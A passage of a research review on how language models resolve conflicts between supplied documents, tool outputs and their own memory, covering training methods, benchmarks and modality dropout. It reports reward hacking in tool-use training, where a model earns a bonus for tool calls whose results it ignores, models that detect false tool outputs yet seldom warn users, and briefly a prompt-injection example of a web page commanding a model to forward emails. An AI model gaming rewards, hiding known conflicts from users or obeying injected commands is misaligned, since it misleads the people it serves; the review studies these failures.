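| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 92.3 | 45.4 | 54.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 69.7 | 30.6 | 54.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 61.2 |

A response counted only if it contained the document's particular false answer, so the results can't be explained by the model learning to avoid famous answers, which could lower this loss without reading the document. Ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful answers hardly helped, raising Qwen2-7B from 24.0 to 24.8 per cent, so the contrast with the stubborn answer seems to matter. Without any training, Qwen2-7B reached 58.0 per cent when the prompt presented the document as somebody's opinion and told the model to follow it.

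The gains have not carried over to every later model. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Context-DPO raised exact matches on ConFiQA's one-fact questions from 49.0 to 76.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen3-8B went from 64.2 to 63.9. Qwen3-8B's scores changed by at most 0.3 points on each of five datasets. Training evidently changed the model very little, which may be due to the settings rather than the method.

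#### Rewards for short and long answers

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CANOE, a method that uses reinforcement learning. Its 10,000 training questions come with four kinds of passages. Some state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, some are mixed with passages about other facts, and some contain a false answer that the model must repeat.

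At first, Si and colleagues rewarded only a correct short answer. The models learned to copy fragments of the document and lost the ability to write longer answers. The final method asks for reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one, and adds three rewards of 0 or 1:

$$R = R_{\text{short}} + R_{\text{long}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The long answer earns a reward if the model can still answer the question correctly when the long answer replaces the document. This test catches a long answer that omits the key fact, but it would not catch one that states the fact and adds invented details. If the model already knows the fact, even a useless long answer might pass, so the altered documents are the strictest part of the test.

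Si and colleagues report that CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6 per cent, and that a model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-4o. Two of those tasks use altered documents, and GPT-4o's exact-match score on one of them was only 31.5 per cent. Part of the smaller model's lead may therefore come from a greater tendency to repeat false information from a document. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants the model to follow the document, but someone who asks a search assistant for a fact usually wants the true answer.

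### Rewarding a model for resisting a bad document

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains in the opposite direction. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, supplies a model with documents found by a search.) Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, addresses a problem with GRPO. A model shown a persuasive false document may never produce the answer it remembers, so that answer never earns a reward.

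Knowledgeable-R1 therefore samples some answers to the bare question and others to the question with the document. It then treats the answers from memory as if the model had given them with the document in view, and compares them with the document-based answers in one pool. If $U$ is the set of all the rewards in the pool, a memory answer with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(U)}{\operatorname{std}(U)}.$$

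Suppose a model gives four answers based on a false document, all wrong, and four from memory, three of them right. Ordinary GRPO uses only the first four answers, so every advantage is zero. When all eight are pooled, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right answer from memory then gets an advantage of about 1.29, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer despite the document. The full method also rewards accuracy on the question alone and compares the document-based answers with one another.

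The method multiplies any negative advantage for an answer from memory by a factor $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1, so that a few failures do not train the model to stop using memory. On ConFiQA, $\beta$ fell to 0.01 within eight steps. The model then received full credit for correct answers from memory that contradicted the document, and almost no penalty for wrong ones. This preserves the use of memory but also biases the model towards it.

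Half of the ConFiQA training documents were right and half were wrong. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the three ConFiQA question types, calculated from the paper's separate results for each type.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, right document | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong document | Llama3.1-8B, right document | Llama3.1-8B, wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.0 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 |
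| Document, no training | 68.8 | 10.9 | 67.8 | 21.4 |
| GRPO | 78.3 | 24.2 | 80.1 | 38.8 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 78.0 | 47.0 |

When the supplied documents were wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by 12.7 points for Qwen and 8.2 for Llama. The paper's main reported gain of 22.89 points covers only questions that Qwen could already answer from memory. About half of Qwen's total improvement over the untrained model, and two thirds of Llama's, came from ordinary GRPO on the same documents. Much of the resistance to wrong documents therefore came from including them in training and rewarding correct answers.

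When the documents were right, Knowledgeable-R1 lost 1.2 points with Qwen and 2.1 with Llama, although the paper's abstract claims no loss. The paper reports that giving more weight to the document-based answers can close this gap while keeping most of the resistance to wrong documents. It also reports that Knowledgeable-R1 still beat GRPO on wrong documents when only 1 per cent of the training documents were wrong, the same share of errors that changed the preference in Kim and colleagues' pretraining runs.

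### What decides a conflict at test time

Published results vary widely on how models handle conflicts between their memory and a supplied document. In one early study, models kept their remembered answer about 47 per cent of the time, and in another they accepted the document about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the first study used passages with swapped names, which could be incoherent, and the second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

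Jeripity Venkata then tested five recent models on 450 questions about facts such as a film's director, using one confident false sentence as the document. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. Jeripity Venkata later repeated the test on 100 of these questions, telling the model which source to use. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, in per cent. A fact counts as better known if its subject's Wikipedia page has more views.

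| Model | Sentence first, well-known facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the models answered first, they kept their answers more often on well-known facts than on obscure ones, as Kim and colleagues' small transformer did with common and rare people. This is partly reasonable, because the models were right on only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions without any document, so they often had no correct answer to keep on obscure facts. DeepSeek's low figures in this condition are also hard to interpret, because a quarter of its responses contained neither answer.

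The instruction had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when instructed to use only the document. When instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models rarely gave the false answer, so their earlier reliance on the document was a default that instructions could override. The other two models still gave the false answer in more than half the cases.

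Models are less likely to follow an instruction to ignore a passage when the passage is plausible. *Task Matters* gave GPT-5.2 full passages and multiple-choice questions and told it to answer from its own knowledge. Accuracy was 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with the model's belief, 71.8 per cent when it made an implausible case for another answer, and 33.7 per cent when it made a plausible one. The plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer, so the model failed to follow the instruction when it switched answers, but the new answer was not always factually wrong. GPT-5.2 also relied on its own knowledge when told to use only the passage, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its belief. Asking for a written rationale made models rely more on the passage, which improved accuracy when they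 were told to use the passage and reduced it when they were told to use memory.

#### Stated authority

A model can also follow a supplied claim over its own memory because the claim sounds official. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told models either that grass is "definitely purple" or that there is an unverified rumour that it is purple, then asked for its colour. Across questions like this, Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer 90 per cent of the time after the confident version and 14 per cent after the rumour. Citing evidence, a credible source or a consensus had related effects. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

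To find out whether the model uses an internal signal of authority, they measured how its activations differed between high- and low-authority prompts in which the claim was true. This gave a direction $s$ in the space of activations. They then took pairs of prompts with a false claim and exchanged only the part of the activation that lies along $s$:

$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s, \qquad z = s^\top h$$

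Here $h_L$ is the activation for the rumour, and $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the positions of the confident prompt and the rumour along that direction. They also made the reverse exchange. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates of following the two original claims, and the arrows mark the rates after each exchange, the effect is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H}-p_L)+(p_H-p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H-p_L}.$$

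The result was 68 per cent for Qwen, 56 for Llama and 30 for OLMo, compared with almost zero for random directions. The formula adds two effects, so an exchange that fully reversed the behaviour would score 200 per cent. The average shift each way was therefore 34, 28 and 15 per cent of the gap. This is clear evidence that the direction plays a causal role, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained. The direction also transferred poorly. On questions about materials, a direction learned from colour questions closed 9 per cent of the gap, while one learned from materials questions closed 57 per cent.

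An authoritative tone is a reasonable cue if reliable sources are more likely to use one. But anyone can write "definitely", so it protects poorly against a document written to mislead.

### Which policy is right when documents can be wrong

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) begins with two answers that followed web pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article, even though the model's memory held more accurate information. The paper treats the choice between document and memory as a Bayesian decision that starts from how often documents are right in a particular deployment and adjusts for evidence about the specific case.

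Let $d$ be the probability that a document is right and $m$ the probability that memory is right on a given kind of question. Assume that their errors are independent and that they never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the odds that the document is the one that is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{document right, memory wrong})}{P(\text{memory right, document wrong})} = \frac{d\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-d)}.$$

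These odds are above 1 exactly when $d$ is greater than $m$. Suppose a model knows 40 per cent of its questions well ($m = 0.98$) and the other 60 per cent poorly ($m = 0.5$). It can always follow the document, always follow memory, or use memory for the questions it knows well and the document for the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each strategy.

| Documents right | Always document | Always memory | Memory if well known, otherwise document |
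|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0 | 69.2 | 98.6 |
| 90% | 90.0 | 69.2 | 93.2 |
| 40% | 40.0 | 69.2 | 63.2 |

Each policy is best in one row of the table. With a carefully edited database, the model should follow the document even when it contradicts a fact the model knows well. With ordinary search results, using the model's confidence to choose between memory and the document removes about a third of the errors. If most documents are wrong, memory is better even on questions the model knows poorly.

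Each training method implies a value of $d$. Context-DPO and CANOE reward the document's answer even when it is false, which amounts to setting $d$ to 1. Knowledgeable-R1 trains on an even mixture of right and wrong documents, which corresponds to $d = 0.5$ and is probably too pessimistic for most uses. On the averages above, Knowledgeable-R1 beats GRPO when more than about 8 per cent of documents are wrong for Qwen, and more than about 21 per cent for Llama.

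Training after pretraining can change how much a model relies on its memory. Kim and colleagues trained their synthetic models for another 500 steps. With clean documents, a model that had learned to trust memory came to rely on it less. With documents that contained errors, a model that had trusted everything came to rely more on memory, especially for facts it was confident about. Kim and colleagues suggest including more errors in training for models that will search the open web and fewer for those that will use curated legal or medical databases.

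A good policy also needs evidence about the individual document beyond its disagreement with memory. According to *Don't Pick a Winner*, the divergence between a model's predictions with and without a document rises when the document is wrong, but by the same amount whether or not the model's own answer is right. Methods that respond to divergence by pushing the model towards the document therefore push hardest where the document is wrong. In *TrustMargin*, Jingyan Xu (2026) likewise found that when answers with and without retrieval differed, either could be better. Xu's method needs no training and uses the model's probabilities to check whether the retrieved answer is plausible given the model's memory, and whether the passage supports that answer to this particular question or only makes it prominent. Across two datasets and three sizes of Llama model, this did better than either always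 or never using retrieval, though it recovered only part of the gain from always choosing the better answer.

In the worked example, if documents are right 90 per cent of the time and one contradicts a well-known fact, the odds that the document is right are only about 0.18, so the model should rely on memory. If the document also has a feature that is ten times as common in true documents as in false ones, such as a verifiable official source, the odds rise to about 1.8. The document is then right with a probability of about 65 per cent, and the model should follow it. The model should also rely on the document for facts that change over time, because its memory may be out of date. After an election, it may be as confident about the previous prime minister as before, even though $m$ for that question has dropped to zero.

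## Tool results against the model's own answer

A supplied document is in the prompt from the start, whereas an agent gets a tool result only by asking for it. Training may encourage models to trust these results. If a calculator or search engine is nearly always right during training, a model can get almost all the available reward by copying the tool's output, and checking that output can even lower the score.

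Suppose the tool is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of training questions, and the model alone is right on 60 per cent. One policy copies every result and earns $1-\varepsilon$. Another checks each result, catches half of the errors, wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the correct results, and answers by itself whenever it rejects one. It earns

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-0.02\times 0.4)+\varepsilon\times 0.5\times 0.6.$$

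If 1 per cent of tool results are wrong, copying them earns 0.990 and checking them earns 0.985. If 10 per cent are wrong, copying earns 0.900 and checking earns 0.923. Checking earns more than copying once the error rate exceeds about 2.6 per cent.

This is an inference from how rewards work. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with tools that fail at different rates, much as Kim and colleagues varied the errors in their synthetic biographies. Most of the evidence on tools comes instead from already trained models and a few attempts to retrain them.

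### How often models accept false results

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tools and altered the part of each result that mattered for the answer. In the first test, models searched the web to answer 418 factual questions. In the second, they asked a sub-agent, another language model, to summarise papers and novels, and each summary contained one false central claim. In the third, they ran their own code to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and the tool multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models adopted plausible errors. Override again covers only questions they could answer unaided.

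| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Lack of ability does not explain the results for code. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6 per cent of the arithmetic problems unaided, but accepted the false output on 60.2 per cent of those it could solve. A model's behaviour with one tool also does not predict its behaviour with another. Muse-Glimmer-30B had an override rate of 4.7 per cent with code and 59.1 per cent with search.

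The models could discover the error much more easily with code than with search. The code tool altered every number, so a program that printed the number 1 would have exposed it. With search, another model rewrote the results of each query to support the false answer and remove the true one, so searching again helped little. A model needs good grounds to prefer its memory to search results that all seem to agree, especially on a question whose answer changes over time. Even so, the override rate was 53.9 per cent on facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after searching.

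*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that persistently misleading feedback can leave an agent worse off than no feedback, but that an agent can recover if it still has access to correct evidence.

Models resisted some errors more than others. They adopted 56.3 per cent of the false code outputs that kept the right sign and 14.7 per cent of those with the sign reversed. Adoption was 13.0 per cent for addition and 57.1 per cent for logarithms, where a wrong value is harder to spot. Nearly every model also ran more code when the outputs were false, which suggests that they detected a problem. Two Qwen models that write out their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of the cases where they then adopted a false output. But across search and code, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that contained a false result included a warning to the user, or 1.5 per cent with Muse excluded.

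Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49 and 59 per cent of the false results, with override rates of 33 to 40 per cent. Errors also compounded when a task needed two tools. When six models had to find a literary fact and then use it in a calculation, their accuracy fell from about 98 per cent with correct results to between 20 and 26 per cent when both tools returned wrong ones.

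Planted errors may mislead models more often than the mistakes tools usually make. *ToolGate* (2026) examined ordinary tool calls by an agent that answers questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent already had the right answer and the tool returned a wrong result. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9 per cent). This figure is only a rough estimate, because a vision-language model judged which results were wrong, and two rounds of such judging disagreed on 35 per cent of the cases.

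### The same false number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same false information in three ways: as a tool result, as something the user had found, and under a heading that marked it as context. The table shows how often the models adopted it, in per cent.

| Information | From the tool | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
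| Sub-agent's summary | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Code output | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

On calculations the models could solve unaided, the tool's answer overrode the model's own in 39.4 per cent of cases, while the user's answer did so in 0.2 per cent. Whether the content came from the tool or the user mattered much less for search results and summaries.

Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in the tools available and the structure of the interaction. When the model had the code tool, the prompt told it to use the tool. When the user supplied the number, the model had no program to run and probably worked out the answer itself, which would have revealed the error. A model also has more reason to trust the output of a program it has just written than a number of unknown origin. The experiment therefore shows that resistance to false numbers in a prompt does not carry over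 to tool use, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the "tool" label alone.

#### Believing a result and obeying it

A tool result can contain instructions as well as facts. If a web page gives the wrong name for the German chancellor, a model that believes it makes a factual error. A page might instead contain a command to forward the user's emails, and a model that obeys it lets the page's author take over the task.

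Developers address the second problem by training models to rank instructions by source. In the instruction hierarchy that OpenAI researchers described in 2024, the developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then text from tools. In some training examples, a command from a lower-ranking source conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, and the model learns to give the answer it would have given without that command. The model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the task.

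This ranking determines whose instructions a model should follow, not whose factual claims it should believe. The false tool results that Yang and colleagues used contained no commands, so a model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still accept every one of them. Models were far more willing to accept a false product from a calculator than from a user, even though the user has more authority to give instructions.

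### Training models on false results

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce how often models adopted false search results, using three common kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning used 194 successful examples with correct search results, and a second version added 64 examples in which a model resisted a false result. DPO used 327 pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair given the same false result, and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it. GRPO used 452 questions, each once with correct results and once with corrupted ones, and rewarded correct answers in both cases.

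The first row of the table gives percentages before this training, and the other rows give changes in percentage points. "Accuracy" is measured with correct search results, and "adoption" is measured with plausible false ones.

| Training | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B adoption | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B adoption | Gemma-4-31B accuracy | Gemma-4-31B adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
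| *Before training* | *92.8* | *83.1* | *94.5* | *68.8* | *95.5* | *67.2* |
| Supervised | −1.2 | −1.2 | −11.0 | +12.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 |
| Supervised, with resistance | −2.2 | −4.5 | −8.9 | +9.7 | −3.6 | +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

GRPO lowered adoption in one model and raised it slightly in two, but all three intervals include zero, so it may have had no effect on any of them. The Qwen comparison is also less reliable because the runs before and after GRPO handled the context differently. DPO lowered adoption in all three models, though only Qwen's interval excludes zero. Supervised training lowered adoption most in GPT-OSS and Gemma, possibly because Qwen wrote all the training examples.

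Rewarding correct answers under both conditions failed in the search training, although ordinary GRPO made models more resistant to wrong documents in the Knowledgeable-R1 experiments. Several features of the search training may explain why.

The reward does not penalise adopting a false search result in itself. A model that doesn't know the true answer earns 0 whether it repeats the false one or declines to choose between the search results and its own doubts. Many of the training questions probably concerned facts the models didn't know, since one source, PopQA, deliberately includes obscure subjects. Each GRPO group also had only four answers, and if the false result misled all four, the model learned nothing from that group.

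Few of the training examples resembled the test. Only 113 of the corrupted examples, about a quarter, consistently supported a plausible false answer. Half used an unrelated or invented answer, which is easier to reject. In the remaining quarter, one search result gave the false answer and the other four gave the true one, so the model could earn the reward by following the majority, which doesn't help when the true answer is missing from the results. With so few relevant examples and only 226 training steps, the experiment is weak evidence that reinforcement learning cannot teach this kind of resistance.

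Yang and colleagues also trained Gemma-4-12B to imitate a teacher model's probabilities, with false results in 10, 25 or 80 per cent of the examples. This is the closest they came to varying a tool's reliability in training. Adoption was 79.1 per cent before this training and between 80.6 and 82.2 per cent after it, while accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1 per cent to between 58.6 and 73.0. The fall in accuracy suggests that the training went badly, so these runs are weak evidence about the effect of the error rate.

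Models seem to carry some internal trace of the error even when they accept a false code output. In three models, a simple classifier could use internal activity to distinguish correct from false outputs that the model had accepted. Its accuracy was almost perfect, though it may partly have picked up visible oddities such as a wrong sign. When Yang and colleagues shifted Qwen3-30B's activity slightly in the direction associated with false outputs, adoption fell from 58 to 45 per cent on 100 new problems, and accuracy rose from 23 to 29 per cent. The other two models showed no comparable gain in accuracy, and a stronger shift disrupted Qwen's answers even when the outputs were correct.

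### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Changing the prompt achieved more than most of the training. One prompt instructed six models to compare each tool result with their existing knowledge. Another instructed them to make another tool call for independent evidence if a result conflicted with that knowledge. Each table cell gives accuracy when the results were correct, then the adoption rate when they were false, both in per cent.

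| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 75.4 | 68.1 / 39.0 | 99.8 / 40.2 |
| Compare with own knowledge | 90.9 / 67.6 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 100.0 / 31.2 |
| Verify conflicts | 94.2 / 70.0 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 |

Verification made models less likely to adopt false tool outputs without lowering their accuracy. The average reduction was largest for code, where a further check could reveal the error, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code outputs fell by 29 points, while Gemma-4-31B's did not fall.

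Comparison reduced adoption more for search and summaries, but it also lowered accuracy for both. For search, nearly all of the loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results dropped from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent. With false results, it received the planted answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with 381 under the verification prompt. It may have searched less and relied on its own answers even when it needed search to answer correctly.

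Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to the false search results and told the models to consider the labels. On average, the models adopted the false answer 70.3 per cent of the time when the label was "low" and 74.9 per cent when it was "high". On questions where the false answer reached the model both with the "low" label and with no label, the "low" label reduced adoption by 4.0 percentage points. When the models weren't told to consider the labels, none of the labels had a clear average effect. A search provider could supply such labels cheaply, but the models still adopted most of the results marked as unreliable.

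### Deferring to a graph-network tool

Copying a tool's answer is often sensible if the tool is better than the model. Wang and Vemuri (2026) studied such a case in *When the Tool Decides*. An agent had to assign scientific papers to one of 40 subject classes and could consult a graph neural network (GNN) trained to classify papers from their text and the citations between them. The agent could also ask for a score that indicated when the GNN was likely to be wrong.

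The Qwen2.5-7B agent's final answer matched the GNN's prediction about 98 per cent of the time. The agent made only one tool call in 83 per cent of cases, although it was allowed six. Under the prompt, it had to consult its tools first but could reject their results. The table shows accuracy by the share of a paper's citation neighbours that belong to the same class as the paper. In a separate set-up, the agent could look up the neighbours' known classes instead of using the GNN.

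| Neighbours in the same class | Agent, no tool | GNN alone | Agent with GNN | Agent with neighbours' classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 30 to 70% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 70% or more | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

To measure how much accuracy the agent loses by deferring to the GNN, Wang and Vemuri use hindsight to choose the best answer for each paper from the three set-ups with an agent. This would have raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.22. The figure overstates the loss, because the agent with the GNN did not have the neighbour tool, and no agent has hindsight. When they predicted which answer to trust from information available at the time, such as the GNN's confidence, their best estimate recovered about a third of the possible gain. The agent's unaided answers were much worse than the GNN's in every row, so it had good reason to defer most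 of the time, even if it never examined the evidence that might have identified the exceptions.

Agreement with the GNN rose from 0.60 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.97 at 3 billion and 0.98 at 7 billion, so the effect of size levelled off early. Two other 7-billion-parameter models deferred much less: Mistral agreed with the GNN 53 per cent of the time and OLMo 60 per cent. However, they classified only 32 and 36 per cent of papers correctly, while copying the GNN would have given 49 per cent.

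Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect of size. Their 14 models include six pairs in which one is a larger or more capable version of the other. Across the three tools, the stronger version adopted fewer plausible errors in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions were the larger Qwen reasoning model with sub-agent summaries and the larger GPT-OSS model with code.

The two results are compatible, because Wang and Vemuri measured agreement with a tool that was usually more accurate than the model, while Yang and colleagues measured how often models accepted false tool results. Very small models may also have trouble using a tool's output at all, so some of the increase in agreement with model size may reflect better tool use. A larger model can answer more questions correctly on its own, so it has more chances to reject a false result, but Yang and colleagues' override rates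 show that it often accepts the result anyway.

### Tools the model calls but does not use

Reinforcement learning can also cause the opposite failure, where a model stops using a tool or calls it and ignores the result. Several groups have encountered this problem with tools for zooming in on part of an image. The model already sees the whole image, so it can often answer without zooming, and it may stop zooming while its early attempts still earn less reward than answering directly.

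Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, first taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom into images and select video frames, using worked examples. They then trained it with a reward for correct answers. The share of responses that used a visual operation fell from about 0.55 to zero within 240 steps. To prevent this, they changed the reward to

$$r' = r + \alpha\,\max(H-u,\,0)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{operation used}] + \beta\,\min(N-n,\,0),$$

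where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $u$ is the share of responses to the same question that use an operation, $H$ is a target for that share, $n$ is the number of operations in the response and $N$ is the most allowed without a penalty. If the target is 0.5 and only 0.2 of the responses zoom, each of those gets a bonus of $0.3\alpha$. The bonus disappears once the share reaches the target.

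With the bonus, the model kept using the operations, and after about 200 steps its use of them rose to 80 per cent. A variant trained without examples of recovering from mistakes exploited the bonus. It used the operations more and more, and an increasing share of them failed. Some responses contained an error message from the tool and still gave the right answer, so the model was earning one reward for the call and another for an answer it had reached without the tool's result.

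The model averaged 70.1 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 75.0 after training without the bonus, and 77.5 after training with it. The model trained without the bonus had learned to avoid the operations, but it still improved about two thirds as much as the model trained with it.

#### Bonuses for correct answers only

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, gave the bonus only to responses that zoomed in and answered correctly. They trained the same base model without worked examples, on questions chosen partly because zooming in helped answer them. The table shows percentage accuracy on three sets of questions about small details in large images.

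| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Reasoning in text only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zoom available, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for any zoom | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus for zoom and correct answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

The version with a bonus tied to correct answers did best of the three with a zoom tool. Without any bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. Giving up the tool does not fully explain the low HR-Bench scores in the third row, because the model trained to reason only in text never zoomed either, and it did as well as the best version on the 4K images. The tool helped most clearly on the 8K images, where details are hardest to see in the original view.

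Even when the bonus depends on a correct answer, a model can earn it without using the crop. It could crop a patch of sky, answer correctly from the full image, and get the same bonus as a model that found the answer in the crop. The crops did overlap more with the relevant objects as training went on, so the model was learning where to look, but this doesn't show that its answers depended on the crops.

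#### Gains with and without the tool

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested models with and without the zoom tool throughout training. Let $F$ be the questions a model gets wrong without the tool and $S$ those it gets right. The gain and harm from tool calls are then

$$\text{gain} = P(F)\,P(\text{call}\mid F)\,P(\text{right}\mid \text{call},F), \qquad \text{harm} = P(S)\,P(\text{call}\mid S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{call},S).$$

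The study trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with this tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did. The reward depended only on the final answer. By the study's measure, changes in the tool's effect made up 30 per cent of the total change in the first model and 22 per cent in the second. The rest was improvement that also appeared without the tool. In tool-free tests, models trained without the tool were 64.4 and 67.8 per cent accurate, about the same as the 63.6 and 68.1 per cent for those trained with it.

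Training mostly made the tool less harmful, and did little to help the model use it on questions it still couldn't answer without it. Ma and colleagues inspected 99 persistent failures in which Qwen2.5-VL had called the tool. In 52 the crop was wrong, and in 10 the target was still hard to see. In the other 37, the crop contained enough evidence, but the model still answered wrongly.

Qwen2.5-VL kept using the tool in these runs, although it received no bonus for doing so. About 80 per cent of the training questions came from high-resolution datasets chosen to encourage zooming, so the tool may have helped early enough in training for the model to keep using it. When Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers with a tool call, the model called the tool more often on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't, and both gain and harm rose. Qwen3-VL, which could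 already use the tool, changed little.

The way GRPO normalizes rewards may explain why such a small bonus had a visible effect. If two of four correct answers used the tool, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the mean of 1.05 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages that separate two right answers from two wrong ones, even though the tool made no difference to whether the answers were correct.

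Other recent work tries to teach models how to zoom separately from when to zoom. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) argues that a model should master the tool before learning when to use it, and adds a reward for tool use that needs neither worked examples nor extra labels. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supervises tool use directly. Either approach could keep a model practising early in training, when zooming lowers its reward. Researchers could test whether the finished model relies on its crops by replacing each one with a crop from elsewhere in the image and checking whether the answer changes.

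## Hiding or corrupting one channel during training

Researchers can blank a picture or swap a crop to test which channel a trained model relies on. They also do the same during training, so that the two channels are no longer fully redundant. If some training examples lack captions, a model that can only copy captions loses reward on them.

### Modality dropout

The simplest method is modality dropout, which hides whole channels at random. For each training example, the algorithm:

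1. chooses at random which channels to hide, if any
2. replaces each hidden channel with a blank, such as a row of zeros
3. runs the model on the remaining input and compares its output with the original target
4. updates the weights as usual.

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues introduced random hiding of channels in *ModDrop* (2015), for networks that recognise gestures. Ideally they would have trained on every combination of channels at each step, but $K$ channels have $2^K$ combinations, so they sampled one at a time. They first trained a separate part of the network for each channel, then joined the parts and hid each channel 10 per cent of the time.

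The recordings showed people making 20 Italian conversational gestures while saying a matching phrase. The table gives the network's accuracy, in per cent, when a channel was missing during testing.

| Missing channel | Trained without modality dropout | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Video of both hands | 53.1 | 73.3 |
| Positions of the body's joints | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| Sound | 84.1 | 92.6 |

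Without modality dropout, the network depended so heavily on joint positions that its accuracy fell 58 points when they were missing. The other channels evidently contained enough information for about 93 per cent accuracy, but the network hadn't learned to use them without joint positions.

Neverova and colleagues also worked out roughly what the method does in a one-layer network. If two redundant channels contribute $c_A$ and $c_B$ to the output, the average training error is

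$$\tilde E \approx pE - \kappa\,p(1-p)\,c_A c_B,$$

where $E$ is the error with both channels present, $p$ is the probability of keeping a channel and $\kappa$ is a positive factor. The second term favours a large product $c_A c_B$. For a given total, that product is largest when the two contributions are equal, so random dropout spreads the model's reliance over both channels.

Developers later adopted the technique for audio-visual speech recognition, which combines sound with video of the speaker's lips. Meta used it in AV-HuBERT (2022), partly to stop the model from relying too much on sound, which is usually easier to use than lip movements.

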